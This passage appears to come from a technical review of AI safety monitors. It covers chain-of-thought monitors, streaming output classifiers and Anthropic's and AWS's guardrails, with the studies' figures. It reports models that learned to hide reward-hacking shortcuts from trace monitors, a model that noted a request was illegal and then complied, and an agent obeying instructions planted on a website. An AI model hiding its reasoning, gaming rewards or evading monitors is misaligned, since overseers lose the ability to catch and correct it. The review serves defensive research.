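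Training can make a check likely to run but cannot guarantee it. Cao and colleagues also built a faster version of Answer-Then-Check that skips the draft and the check for normal requests. It used about a third fewer tokens than the full method on mathematics problems, but attack success was slightly higher on average by most measures. The model has to decide whether a request is normal before it drafts anything, so a harmful request disguised well enough to pass as normal also avoids the check, which is the problem with exemptions that Anderson warned of.

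Nobody can verify any of these checks in Anderson's sense. Answer-Then-Check at least leaves a written judgement, so an operator can confirm that the model wrote one and look for mistakes in it. PreSafe leaves no record of why the model let a request through. But a written judgement doesn't prove that it determined the answer, and Ri and colleagues found that most apparent changes of mind in a trace had no significant effect.

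Supporters of internal checks can reply that the model has the whole conversation and its own activations, while a separate classifier usually has only text. The model can also give a better response than a refusal. For requests about self-harm, Cao and colleagues trained a model to offer support, where an outside filter could only block the answer. Two judge models preferred the trained model's responses to those of the original model with such a filter in 70 to 83 percent of comparisons.

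Context can also mislead a check. Cao and colleagues used Llama Guard both as an outside filter on the original Llama model and as a judge of the results. The filter received each answer with the disguised request, while the judge received it with the plain request. In 22 percent of cases, the filter passed an answer that the judge then classified as harmful. On a real service, neither a model checking its own draft nor an outside classifier has the plain request. But the model still has the disguised request in its context, while the classifier can judge the answer without reading the request.

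## Measurements of monitors that read the reasoning

A trace monitor, often another language model, flags signs of harm in the reasoning. Unlike the self-checking methods, it is separate from the model it checks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, public institutes and universities, says the operator can respond to a flag by blocking the output, replacing it with a safer action, or examining it more closely.

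The monitor can raise the flag before any answer exists, and often before an agent acts, since agents usually write some reasoning first.

The trace may also contain information that the answer leaves out. During reinforcement learning, developers typically score only a reasoning model's final answer. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the trace to look harmless, and the trace can reveal an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues give examples from tests, including a model that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The trace shows that the instruction came from a web page, whereas a log of the agent's actions would record only a bank transfer, which might well be legitimate.

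A 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues is among the work cited for the claim that monitors that read the reasoning can catch more than monitors of actions alone. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) cite the same study and later ones, and agree that access to the trace often improves monitoring substantially. They add that traces can omit what influenced an answer, or justify a decision after the fact.

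### Why hard tasks push reasoning into the text

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a trace might be informative. A model may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't have to, but this tendency could disappear. On hard enough tasks, the model may be unable to succeed without doing so, which would provide a more reliable basis for monitoring.

The argument for this second reason comes from the structure of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from lower layers, for the current token and for earlier ones, but nothing travels from a higher layer back down to a lower one. The only way back is through the text, because the model writes a token and the bottom layer then reads it. For a model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens, the longest chain of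 steps in which each depends on the one before is:

- *L* steps, if the chain never passes through the text
- roughly *L* × *T* steps, if it does

A model with 60 layers can perform 60 dependent steps for a single token and 60,000 over a trace of 1,000 tokens. If a task needs more than 60 dependent steps, the model has to write something in the trace.

Even if a model has to write down some of its reasoning, a monitor may not be able to understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default because models learn to write from human language, but this has only been observed in current models, and the architecture does not guarantee it. The incriminating part of the reasoning also may not need to be written down. A model could write out a long calculation and decide in its activations what to use it for. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms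 require difficult reasoning.

The argument depends on how hard a task must be before a model needs to write out its reasoning, and that threshold has risen. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) pre-release tests of frontier models. Many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news account of the results, gives figures for one of these properties, the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for the models tested earlier.

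Astra's architecture may be part of the explanation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more successive steps of computation internally. This raises *L* without adding any text. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that designs of this kind could remove the need to reason in words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the co-authors. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that he has also warned against a race into unmonitorability.

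### Predicting a refusal from the trace

Many harmful requests are easy enough for a model to answer without putting the relevant reasoning in the trace. A model asked how to smuggle drugs across a border, for example, may already have all the information it needs. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) measured how well monitors do on requests like this.

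They used five open models, three from the s1.1 series and two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and harmful prompts from three public test sets. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model answer from each cut. Each test set's automatic judge labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The monitors then had to predict the label from the prompt and the trace.

The monitors that read the text included general language models such as GPT-4.1, a smaller language model called ModernBERT that Chan and colleagues trained for the task, existing classifiers of harmful text, and seven graduate students. The alternative was a probe that received the model's activations at the end of each sentence instead of the words.

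Chan and colleagues scored each monitor by F1, which combines precision (the share of its "safe" predictions that were right) and recall (the share of safe answers that it identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100, for the smallest s1.1 model with traces of 500 tokens.

| Predictor | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
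| Random guesses in the right proportion | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, reading the trace | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the trace | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmful-text classifier, reading the trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

Random guessing is a low baseline because its score is roughly the share of answers that were safe. A predictor that called every answer safe would therefore score about 43, 39 and 50 on the three sets. GPT-4.1-nano scored only 5 to 12 points higher than that, while the probe scored 24 to 32 points higher.

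On a sample of 60 cases, GPT-4.1 and all of the students scored below a probe trained on only 100 examples. Students who had studied those labeled examples did worse than students who had not, apparently because they relied on irrelevant cues such as trace length.

Chan and colleagues inspected thousands of traces and found coherent English throughout, but harmless-looking traces often led to harmful answers, and vice versa. In one case the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the instructions anyway. A monitor that treated the model's recognition of harm as a sign of refusal would have been wrong here, as it would have been with the medical requests, where Gemma registered concern but sometimes complied.

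The comparison has weaknesses that favour the probe. For the distilled Llama model, one harmful-text classifier did better than the probe (61.1 against 54.2) on a second measure, which covers every alarm threshold. The F1 scores treat safe answers as the target, so they measure how well a monitor identifies refusals, not what share of harmful answers it would miss. The models had received mathematical training that is known to damage earlier safety training, and no further safety training to repair the damage. The language models used as monitors date from 2025, so current ones may read traces better.

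Chan and colleagues also tested how early a probe could predict the outcome. In the same model, with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens, the probe's F1 rose almost linearly from about 50 before the trace began to between 75 and 80 at its end. They judged that a reliable prediction needs about half the trace. Ri and colleagues found that refusals rarely changed after the first fifth of the trace. The two studies used mostly different models, and both results can hold because an outcome may be settled some time before a probe can detect it.

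These measurements fit Korbak and colleagues' argument better than they first appear to. If a trace is reliable only when the task forces the model to reason in text, a monitor that reads the trace should do best on long plans and worst on direct requests that the model can answer from memory. For a service whose main risk is such direct requests, the trace is weak evidence of whether the answer is safe.

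### Training that changes the trace

Korbak and colleagues list several ways training could make today's informative traces less informative. Developers may reward traces for being short or inoffensive. Reinforcement learning on a larger scale may let the text drift away from ordinary language. Training that makes answers look good can also affect the trace, because the same parameters produce both.

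Anwar and colleagues measured the effect of rewarding brevity. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two downloadable models, to reach correct answers with less reasoning. Another model then rated each trace from 0 to 4 on two qualities that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had separated: legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, meaning whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The combined score was:

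monitorability = √(coverage × legibility)

After 200 training steps, the average had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. These losses are modest, but they matter because nobody intended them and every developer has a commercial reason to make reasoning shorter.

Google described a more serious case in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The figures are in Google's safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The passage concerns a small training run that was not part of any production model.

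During that run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the traces, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the trace. As long as the shortcut still earns a high score, training favours leaving it out. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the telltale features, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled:

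1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

On the same assumption, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10 percent. An operator tracking the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it was growing.

In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the traces were no longer visible to the scoring and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. But the evidence comes from one small run, and telltale features of a solution measure hacking only indirectly.

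Deliberate training pressure can make a monitor much less effective still. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on short programming tasks, rewarding it for passing the tests it was shown and for not alerting a trace monitor. They then picked a version that often failed other, hidden tests and concealed this in its trace. The monitor flagged 1.4 percent of that model's hacks, a lower rate than the 2.9 percent for its other solutions. Because they selected this version for its concealment, the figures don't show what such training usually produces.

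The purpose of that experiment was to repair the damage. Anwar and colleagues gave the model further training that rewards traces for carrying information about the answer. For a prompt *x*, they sample *n* pairs of trace and answer, and score the pair (*r*, *a*) by:

[log *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) − log(average of *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*ₖ) over all *n* traces)] / length of *a*

The score is zero if the answer is equally likely after any of the traces, and highest if it is likely only after its own trace. A second term penalizes the model for changing which answers follow a given trace, which discourages it from turning the trace into a private code. After this training, the monitor flagged 37.4 percent of hacks and falsely flagged 3.9 percent of other solutions. Without the second term, it flagged 54.5 percent of hacks, but false alarms rose to 20.1 percent. Rewarding longer traces had almost no effect,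 and the monitor flagged 3.9 percent of hacks at nearly the same trace length.

The score also directly measures the gap between trace and answer, since it measures how much the answer depends on the text that the monitor approved. It does not measure honesty, because a model that refuses a request after every possible trace scores close to zero on that request, however candid the traces are. The repaired monitor still missed more than 60% of hacks.

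The results on training affect how to judge some methods for safer reasoning. Cao and colleagues, for example, reward harmless drafts, which trains the trace directly. The answers became safer too, so the training changed more than the wording of the drafts, but a harmless draft from such a model is weaker evidence than the same draft from a model trained without that reward. Korbak and colleagues recognise this conflict and accept that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour.

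A model that can leave things out of its trace might also do so without any such training. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, compared twelve models on six tests of monitorability published by Guan and colleagues in 2025, in which a monitor has to infer facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Models that were better at omitting material from their traces on instruction often scored lower, while those better at adding material or changing the trace's style more often scored higher. Twelve models are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern suggests that omission is the ability most worth tracking. In AISI's tests, according to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content on instruction, but struggled to do so throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. The tests did not measure how often models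 leave things out without being told to.

### Trace monitors and the three criteria

An operator can easily run a monitor on every trace, but this satisfies the always-invoked criterion only in form. The criterion concerns accesses, and the equivalent here is the reasoning that produces the harm. When a model takes a shortcut without mentioning it, the monitor still runs but never sees the relevant step. By the end of Google's run, a monitor that relied on the model's own mentions could have caught at most 63.6 percent of the shortcuts, even if it read every trace without error. The tools that intercepted system calls failed in a similar way, because they ran on every call while the kernel acted on something other than what they had checked.

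The AISI results suggest that this part of the problem is growing, because a model that can work out more in its activations needs to write less of its reasoning where the monitor can read it.

The monitor meets the tamper-proof criterion as Anderson worded it, because it can run on separate hardware with parameters that the model cannot change. But the model writes all the evidence the monitor reads. The closest precedent is the saved program state in OS/MVT, which the user could edit without touching the system's own code. Users had to edit the saved state deliberately, whereas the model in Google's run did not need to intend to deceive, because training had changed what it wrote.

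A monitor's detection rate describes a particular pair of monitor and model, so training the model further can change the rate even if the monitor stays the same. An operator who relies on an old measurement after the model has been retrained is depending on the kind of remembered check that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their evaluations, publish the results with each model, and consider going back to an earlier version if monitorability falls during training.

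Of the reference monitor criteria, verifiability is the one trace monitors meet least. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), operators typically use one frontier model to monitor another. Such a monitor is as hard to analyze completely as the system it checks, and much harder than GCOS III, which Anderson already considered too large to verify. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

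The probe that Chan and colleagues used reduces the activations to 50 numbers and gives each a weight, so the classifier is small enough to inspect in full. But nobody can inspect whether those 50 numbers mean the same thing for an unfamiliar kind of request, because the activations come from a network of billions of parameters. The probe's advantages are practical. It takes little compute, it did better than the text monitors in most comparisons, and leaving something out of a model's text does not by itself remove it from the activations.

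### The trace as one layer of evidence

Supporters of trace monitoring can object that these criteria are the wrong test. A reference monitor has to stop every unauthorised access on its own, and Korbak and colleagues never proposed that a trace monitor should. They call trace monitoring imperfect in their abstract, recommend it only as an addition to other safety work, and warn against a false sense of security. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that significant technical advances are needed before anyone can build a robust safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) on this kind of monitoring.

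The objection fairly describes what researchers have claimed, but it is less accurate about how operators use the monitors. Korbak and colleagues themselves mention blocking flagged responses. Taylor and colleagues describe a core approach in which monitors read an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and block actions before they cause harm. Whatever its designers call it, a monitor is making an enforcement decision once the absence of a flag lets an action proceed.

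An extra layer adds less protection when it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose an output classifier misses 10 percent of harmful answers and a trace monitor misses 60 percent. If the failures are independent, 6 percent of harmful answers get past both. If every harmful answer that gets past the classifier also comes with a harmless-looking trace, 10 percent still get past both. Korbak and colleagues say only that the layers will "hopefully" fail in different ways. They might, because a trace can reveal an intention that the wording of the answer hides, but two monitors built from similar language models may well misread the same text.

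The evidence supports relying on a trace monitor's alarm much more than on the absence of one. If a model writes that it is about to follow instructions planted by a website, the operator has good grounds to stop it, even if many other traces reveal nothing. Korbak and colleagues point out that even frequent false alarms can be tolerable when the model can easily try again. The absence of an alarm may mean that the model planned nothing harmful, that it could carry out a harmful plan without written reasoning, or that training had taught it to leave the plan out. A service that releases an answer because the trace looked clean assumes the first explanation without ruling out the other two.

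## Experiments with classifiers that read the answer

An output classifier avoids the main weakness of a trace monitor because it checks the text the reader will receive. Its difficulty is timing, because a check on the finished answer either delays delivery or comes after it, while a streaming check must classify the answer before it is complete.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, compared the delays in a simulation. Answers averaged 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks, and each classifier check took 36 milliseconds. A single check at the end adds only 36 milliseconds, but if the answer is streamed, the reader already has all of it by then. If the service holds the answer until the check is done, the reader also waits for the model to write it, which takes two seconds at 80 tokens per second and far longer for a long answer. Pausing the model to check every chunk adds 576 milliseconds.

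The paper's own design, SentGuard, has the model write the next chunk while the classifier checks the last one, and a buffer releases only chunks that have passed. At speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, this added 36 milliseconds, because a chunk took longer to write than to check. At 320 tokens per second, it added 102.5 milliseconds.

Holding text back therefore adds little delay if the service does it a sentence at a time. The reader never receives an unchecked sentence, but the classifier still has to judge each one without the rest of the answer. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes this limitation to streaming guards in general.

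### Training on unfinished text

A classifier trained on complete answers can do badly on fragments. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, showed this with FineHarm, their set of 29,000 prompt-response pairs, about 12,800 of which have harmful responses. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to classify complete responses, and it reached an F1 score of 92.8 out of 100, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. When they applied the same classifier to each response as it grew, the score fell to 78.6. It still caught 98.4 percent of harmful responses but let through only 63.2 percent of harmless ones.

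A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt, without reading the response, would do about as well as the classifier. On FineHarm's overall counts, it would catch 98.8 percent of the harmful responses and let through 62.5 percent of the harmless ones. The classifier may therefore have been reacting to the topic, which is usually clear from the opening words, rather than to anything harmful in the response.

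Li and colleagues' alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from fragments directly. A token scorer estimates how likely each token is to be harmful, given the prompt and the response so far. During training, a second scorer judges the whole response from its last token. The training minimises:

*L* = *αL*_token + (1 − *α*)*L*_whole + *βL*_logic

The first two terms are the errors of the two scorers, and *α* and *β* are weights. The third term makes the scorers consistent with each other. If *h* is the estimated probability that the whole response is harmful and *m* is the highest score of any token in it, then:

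*L*_logic = −log(1 − *h* + *hm*)

This term is zero when *h* is 0 and grows without limit as *h* approaches 1 and *m* approaches 0. It therefore penalises the model for rating a response harmful without rating any token in it harmful. Li and colleagues intended this to make the token scores partly reflect how a response is likely to continue. They discard the whole-response scorer after training.

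In use, the monitor stops the response once it finds *k* harmful tokens. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84 to 98 percent but reduced recall from about 99 to 91 percent. With *k* chosen on separate data, the 7-billion-parameter monitor scored 97.5, higher than the ordinary classifier's score on complete responses. On average, it needed the first 18 percent of a response's tokens. It caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10 percent of tokens and more than 80 percent within the first 30 percent.

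In FineHarm, 18 percent of an average-length harmful response is about 75 words. To judge whether a check at that point is early enough, we need to know where the harm begins, which the percentage doesn't show. *PGuard* (2026) describes a streaming guard that, of the unsafe responses it detects, flags 86.3 percent within the first tenth of the response, but this figure has the same limitation.

### Where a text becomes harmful

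Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence as harmful or not, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. They had tried two other automatic methods but found the labels unreasonable. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, only 46 percent of sentences and 33 percent of words were labeled harmful. The method marks even an ordinary noun as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss nuances of meaning.

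Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, looked instead for the first token at which a response becomes unsafe. They cut each unsafe response after every token and had several language models continue it. A token failed this test if at least 85 percent of the completed responses were unsafe or "controversial", their label for text whose harmfulness depends on context. Because models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, a separate judge model also assessed the text up to the cut, with instructions not to guess what came next. They labeled the first token that failed both tests, and every token after it, as unsafe.

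One test treats text as harmful if it will probably lead to harm, and the other only if it already contains harm. A sentence announcing a list of instructions may count as harmful under the first test but not the second. Qwen3Guard's labels require both, so the classifier learns to flag text only once the harmful content has appeared.

People also find it hard to place the boundary between safe and unsafe text. Annotators agree so poorly about individual tokens that Zhao and colleagues asked them only for the first unsafe sentence, and discarded responses on which the annotators were inconsistent. This left 813 responses without reasoning traces and 569 with them. The test set, which several later studies have used, therefore omits the responses where annotators disagreed most about where the harm began.

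The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags a response after two unsafe tokens in a row, so that one stray score can't stop an answer. On English responses, its largest model had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete responses. In 86 percent of the 813 responses, the first flag fell inside the sentence the annotators had chosen. When responses included reasoning traces, which were harder, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67 percent of cases.

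The streaming version also avoids repeated work. To use the complete-response version on a stream, Zhao and colleagues resubmitted everything written so far after every 32 tokens. For a 320-token response, the complete-response version therefore processes 1,760 tokens, while the streaming version processes 320.

Zhao and colleagues put their streaming classifier into a system called CARE, which holds the latest 40 tokens in a buffer so that it can replace them before they reach the reader. When the classifier flags something, CARE goes back and has the model try again, up to five times, instead of ending the conversation. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, this raised the share of safe responses from a small Qwen model without reasoning from 47.5 to 85.7 percent, and the reader waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

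### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, dispensed with the boundary altogether. Their classifier, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the answer is likely to become. To build its training data, they took the opening part *a*′ of an answer to a prompt *x* and had four language models write four continuations each. The complete-response version of Qwen3Guard then scored each completed answer from 0 to 1. The training target is the average:

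*v*(*x*, *a*′) = (sum of the 16 harm scores) / 16

StreamGuard learns to predict this number from *x* and *a*′, so it needs no continuations when in use. If 12 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75, even if *a*′ itself contains nothing harmful. At the last token, the target is the label of the actual answer.

Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on the 813 responses from the Qwen3Guard test set. A response counts as "on time" if the first flag comes no later than the end of the first unsafe sentence, "late" if it comes afterwards, and "missed" if there is no flag. The table also gives the false-alarm rate on harmless responses that resemble harmful ones. The last two rows are for versions of StreamGuard trained on the highest or lowest of the harm scores instead of their average. All figures are percentages, for models with 8 billion parameters.

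| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard, average score | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The standard version of StreamGuard improved modestly on Qwen3Guard. It stopped about 22 more of the 813 responses on time and missed about 24 fewer, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The other two versions show that a designer can get earlier warnings by accepting more false alarms.

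Forecasting has the same weakness as a check at the end of prefill, because the verdict depends on text that does not exist yet. With a target of 0.75, a quarter of the continuations were harmless, so a service that stops at this point will sometimes stop an answer that would have been harmless. The forecast also describes what the four training models would write, and a model with better safety training might add a warning or refuse after the same opening.

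Unlike a check at the end of prefill, StreamGuard makes a new forecast at every token. If it wrongly forecasts a harmless answer, later forecasts can correct the error as the harmful content gets closer. A false forecast of harm can't be checked this way, because the service stops the answer before anyone sees how it would have ended.

### What "on time" measures

Kavumba and colleagues chose the end of the sentence as their deadline because the annotations don't identify an exact token and harmful sentences often begin with neutral words. This is a reasonable way to use the data, but a flag on the last word of the sentence counts as on time. If the service has no buffer, the reader may have the whole sentence by then. If that sentence contains the one quantity that makes a set of instructions work, the harm has reached the reader even though the flag was correct and counted as on time. A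 classifier that reads only finished answers has the same problem to a greater degree, however accurate it is.

The definition also sets no earliest limit, so a classifier that flagged every response at its first word would score 100 percent. On-time rates therefore mean little without a false-alarm rate. In 91 percent of the 813 responses, the opening sentence is already unsafe, so the test provides little evidence about harm that develops slowly.

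The same classifier can look better or worse under other measures. Yu and colleagues counted the share of unsafe responses that a classifier flags within the first two sentences. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5 percent of unsafe responses this early and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of harmless ones. The largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged 92 percent this early on one of these sets, but only 37 percent on StreamSafe, where responses include reasoning. SentGuard flagged 90 percent on StreamSafe, but had the advantage of training on data from the same source.

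Checking repeatedly creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a classifier checked a harmless answer 16 times, with an independent 1 percent chance of error each time, it would flag the answer at least once in 15 percent of cases. Successive checks cover mostly the same text, so their errors are correlated and the real increase should be smaller. The increase can still be severe for classifiers designed for complete responses, such as LlamaGuard3, which flagged 59 percent of StreamSafe's harmless responses at some point.

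A fairer comparison fixes the false-alarm rate in advance. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) set the threshold of the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard so that it flagged at most 5 percent of a set of safe responses. The classifier then detected 84.7 percent of the 813 unsafe responses, with a median delay of 7 tokens after the unsafe content began. Lowering the limit to 1 percent reduced detection to 61 percent and increased the median delay to 17 tokens.

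Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate may be too high. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier with that rate blocks about ten harmless answers for every harmful one it could catch.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed its classifiers for a narrower task, blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it, estimating at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer.

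The classifier's estimate partway through an answer is also a forecast, because training gives every opening part of an answer the label of the complete text. As training proceeds, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace the current estimate with the highest estimate so far. This matches the classifier's use in a service, where one high estimate ends the answer even if later estimates would have been lower.

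An early prototype of the classifiers would have refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, the model refused more than 95 percent of attempts to get round the safeguards with the classifiers, and 14 percent without them.

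*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each answer together with its prompt because some answers look harmless on their own. Including the prompt seemed to help here, but Cao and colleagues had found that a disguised request led a filter to pass a harmful answer. Because the prompt can either supply missing context or mislead the filter, whether to include it has to be settled by testing.

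Cunningham and colleagues also cut the cost by using two stages. A probe reads the model's activations throughout every exchange, and a separate classifier runs only when the probe's score passes a threshold. The final score combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training the probe raised the labelling problem again. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, and one becomes harmful while the other does not. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening. As a forecast this is correct, but Cunningham and colleagues wanted the probe to treat the opening as harmless until the harm appeared. They therefore weighted the training error at each token *t* by:

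*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / (sum of exp(*z*ₛ/*τ*) over all tokens *s*)

Here *z*ₜ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Training therefore depends mostly on the tokens with the highest harm scores, and a harmless opening to a harmful answer has little effect. Ant Group's Sing Team (2026) objects in *SingProbe Technical Report* that a probe's scores mean little at the start of training, so this weighting can amplify noise. The team trains its own probe with equal weights on all tokens until their scores begin to differ.

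The table compares four versions of Anthropic's system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the target questions Anthropic gave its testers.

| Version | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, prompt and answer read separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
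| One classifier, reading both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal rates are upper limits on the rates of false refusals, since some of the refused requests may have been harmful. They are far lower than the false-alarm rates of the general-purpose classifiers, but the two are only roughly comparable because Anthropic measured refusals on ordinary traffic and for one group of topics, while the other studies used test sets full of sensitive material and covered many kinds of harm.

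The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the last version were only as robust as the earlier system, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. No tester found a way to get detailed answers to all eight target questions from the last version. Expert testers outside the main programme found a way to do so with the two-classifier version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

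Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges, counting an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. A flag near the end of a long answer would count as stopping the attack even if the reader already had most of the instructions.

### Separate from the model, but not proved correct

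Like a separate trace monitor, a classifier with its own parameters comes close to meeting the tamper-proof criterion, but it slows generation. On a single graphics card serving one user, Zibakhsh and colleagues found that running Qwen3Guard beside a model of the same size increased the time per token by 84 to 89 percent. The Sing Team's probe added less than 2 percent, but it detected only 71.8 percent of unsafe responses at the 5 percent false-alarm limit, compared with 84.7 percent for Qwen3Guard. An intermediate design by Zibakhsh and colleagues adds a small trained component to the model and reuses the model's stored results. It detected 83.6 percent and added about 3.5 percent to the time.

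The cheaper designs give up some of the separation, because they depend on the activations of the model they check.

An operator can put an output classifier on every path from the model to a reader, as the always-invoked criterion requires, but the service must also act on the classifier's flags in time. During the tests of Anthropic's prototype, one participant appeared to have defeated the safeguards completely. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but an implementation error had let the service deliver up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

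Using two stages raises the problem of exemptions that Anderson described. In Anthropic's latest version, the probe passes only about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage. The probe alone checks the rest, so the more capable classifier cannot catch what the probe misses there.

None of these classifiers meets the verifiability criterion. Their error rates come from particular test sets and may not hold for new kinds of request. Zhao and colleagues list vulnerability to deliberate attack among Qwen3Guard's limitations.

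Adding a second classifier may help less than it appears to, because many classifiers have a common origin and may therefore miss the same unsafe content. StreamGuard was trained on harm scores from Qwen3Guard, and Zibakhsh and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's streaming version to mark where unsafe content began in their training data.

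## What deployed services document about the delay between output and check

In Yu and colleagues' simulation, holding each sentence until a classifier had passed it added very little delay. Companies that sell access to models, such as Amazon and Microsoft, mostly let developers choose whether to hold streamed text for the check or send it at once, and they document what each setting does.

### Holding the text or sending it first

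Amazon Bedrock gives developers access to language models, and its guardrails filter the models' output. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes two modes. In the default synchronous mode, the guardrails hold one or more chunks of the answer and scan them before sending them on. In asynchronous mode, they send each chunk as soon as it is available and scan it in the background. If the scan finds unsuitable text, the guardrails block later chunks, but the reader may already have the unsuitable ones. A single parameter sets the mode, and AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* lists its values as "sync" and "async".

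AWS says synchronous mode is more accurate because the guardrails scan every chunk before the user receives it. The same classifier can provide this benefit in synchronous mode because it finishes while its verdict can still affect what the user sees.

Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, for example by replacing a phone number with a placeholder. AWS gives no reason, but it's probably because the guardrails can't edit text that has already left the service. In synchronous mode they can hold and change text, like Ligatti and colleagues' edit automaton, but in asynchronous mode they can only stop the answer, and they do so later than Schneider's monitors would.

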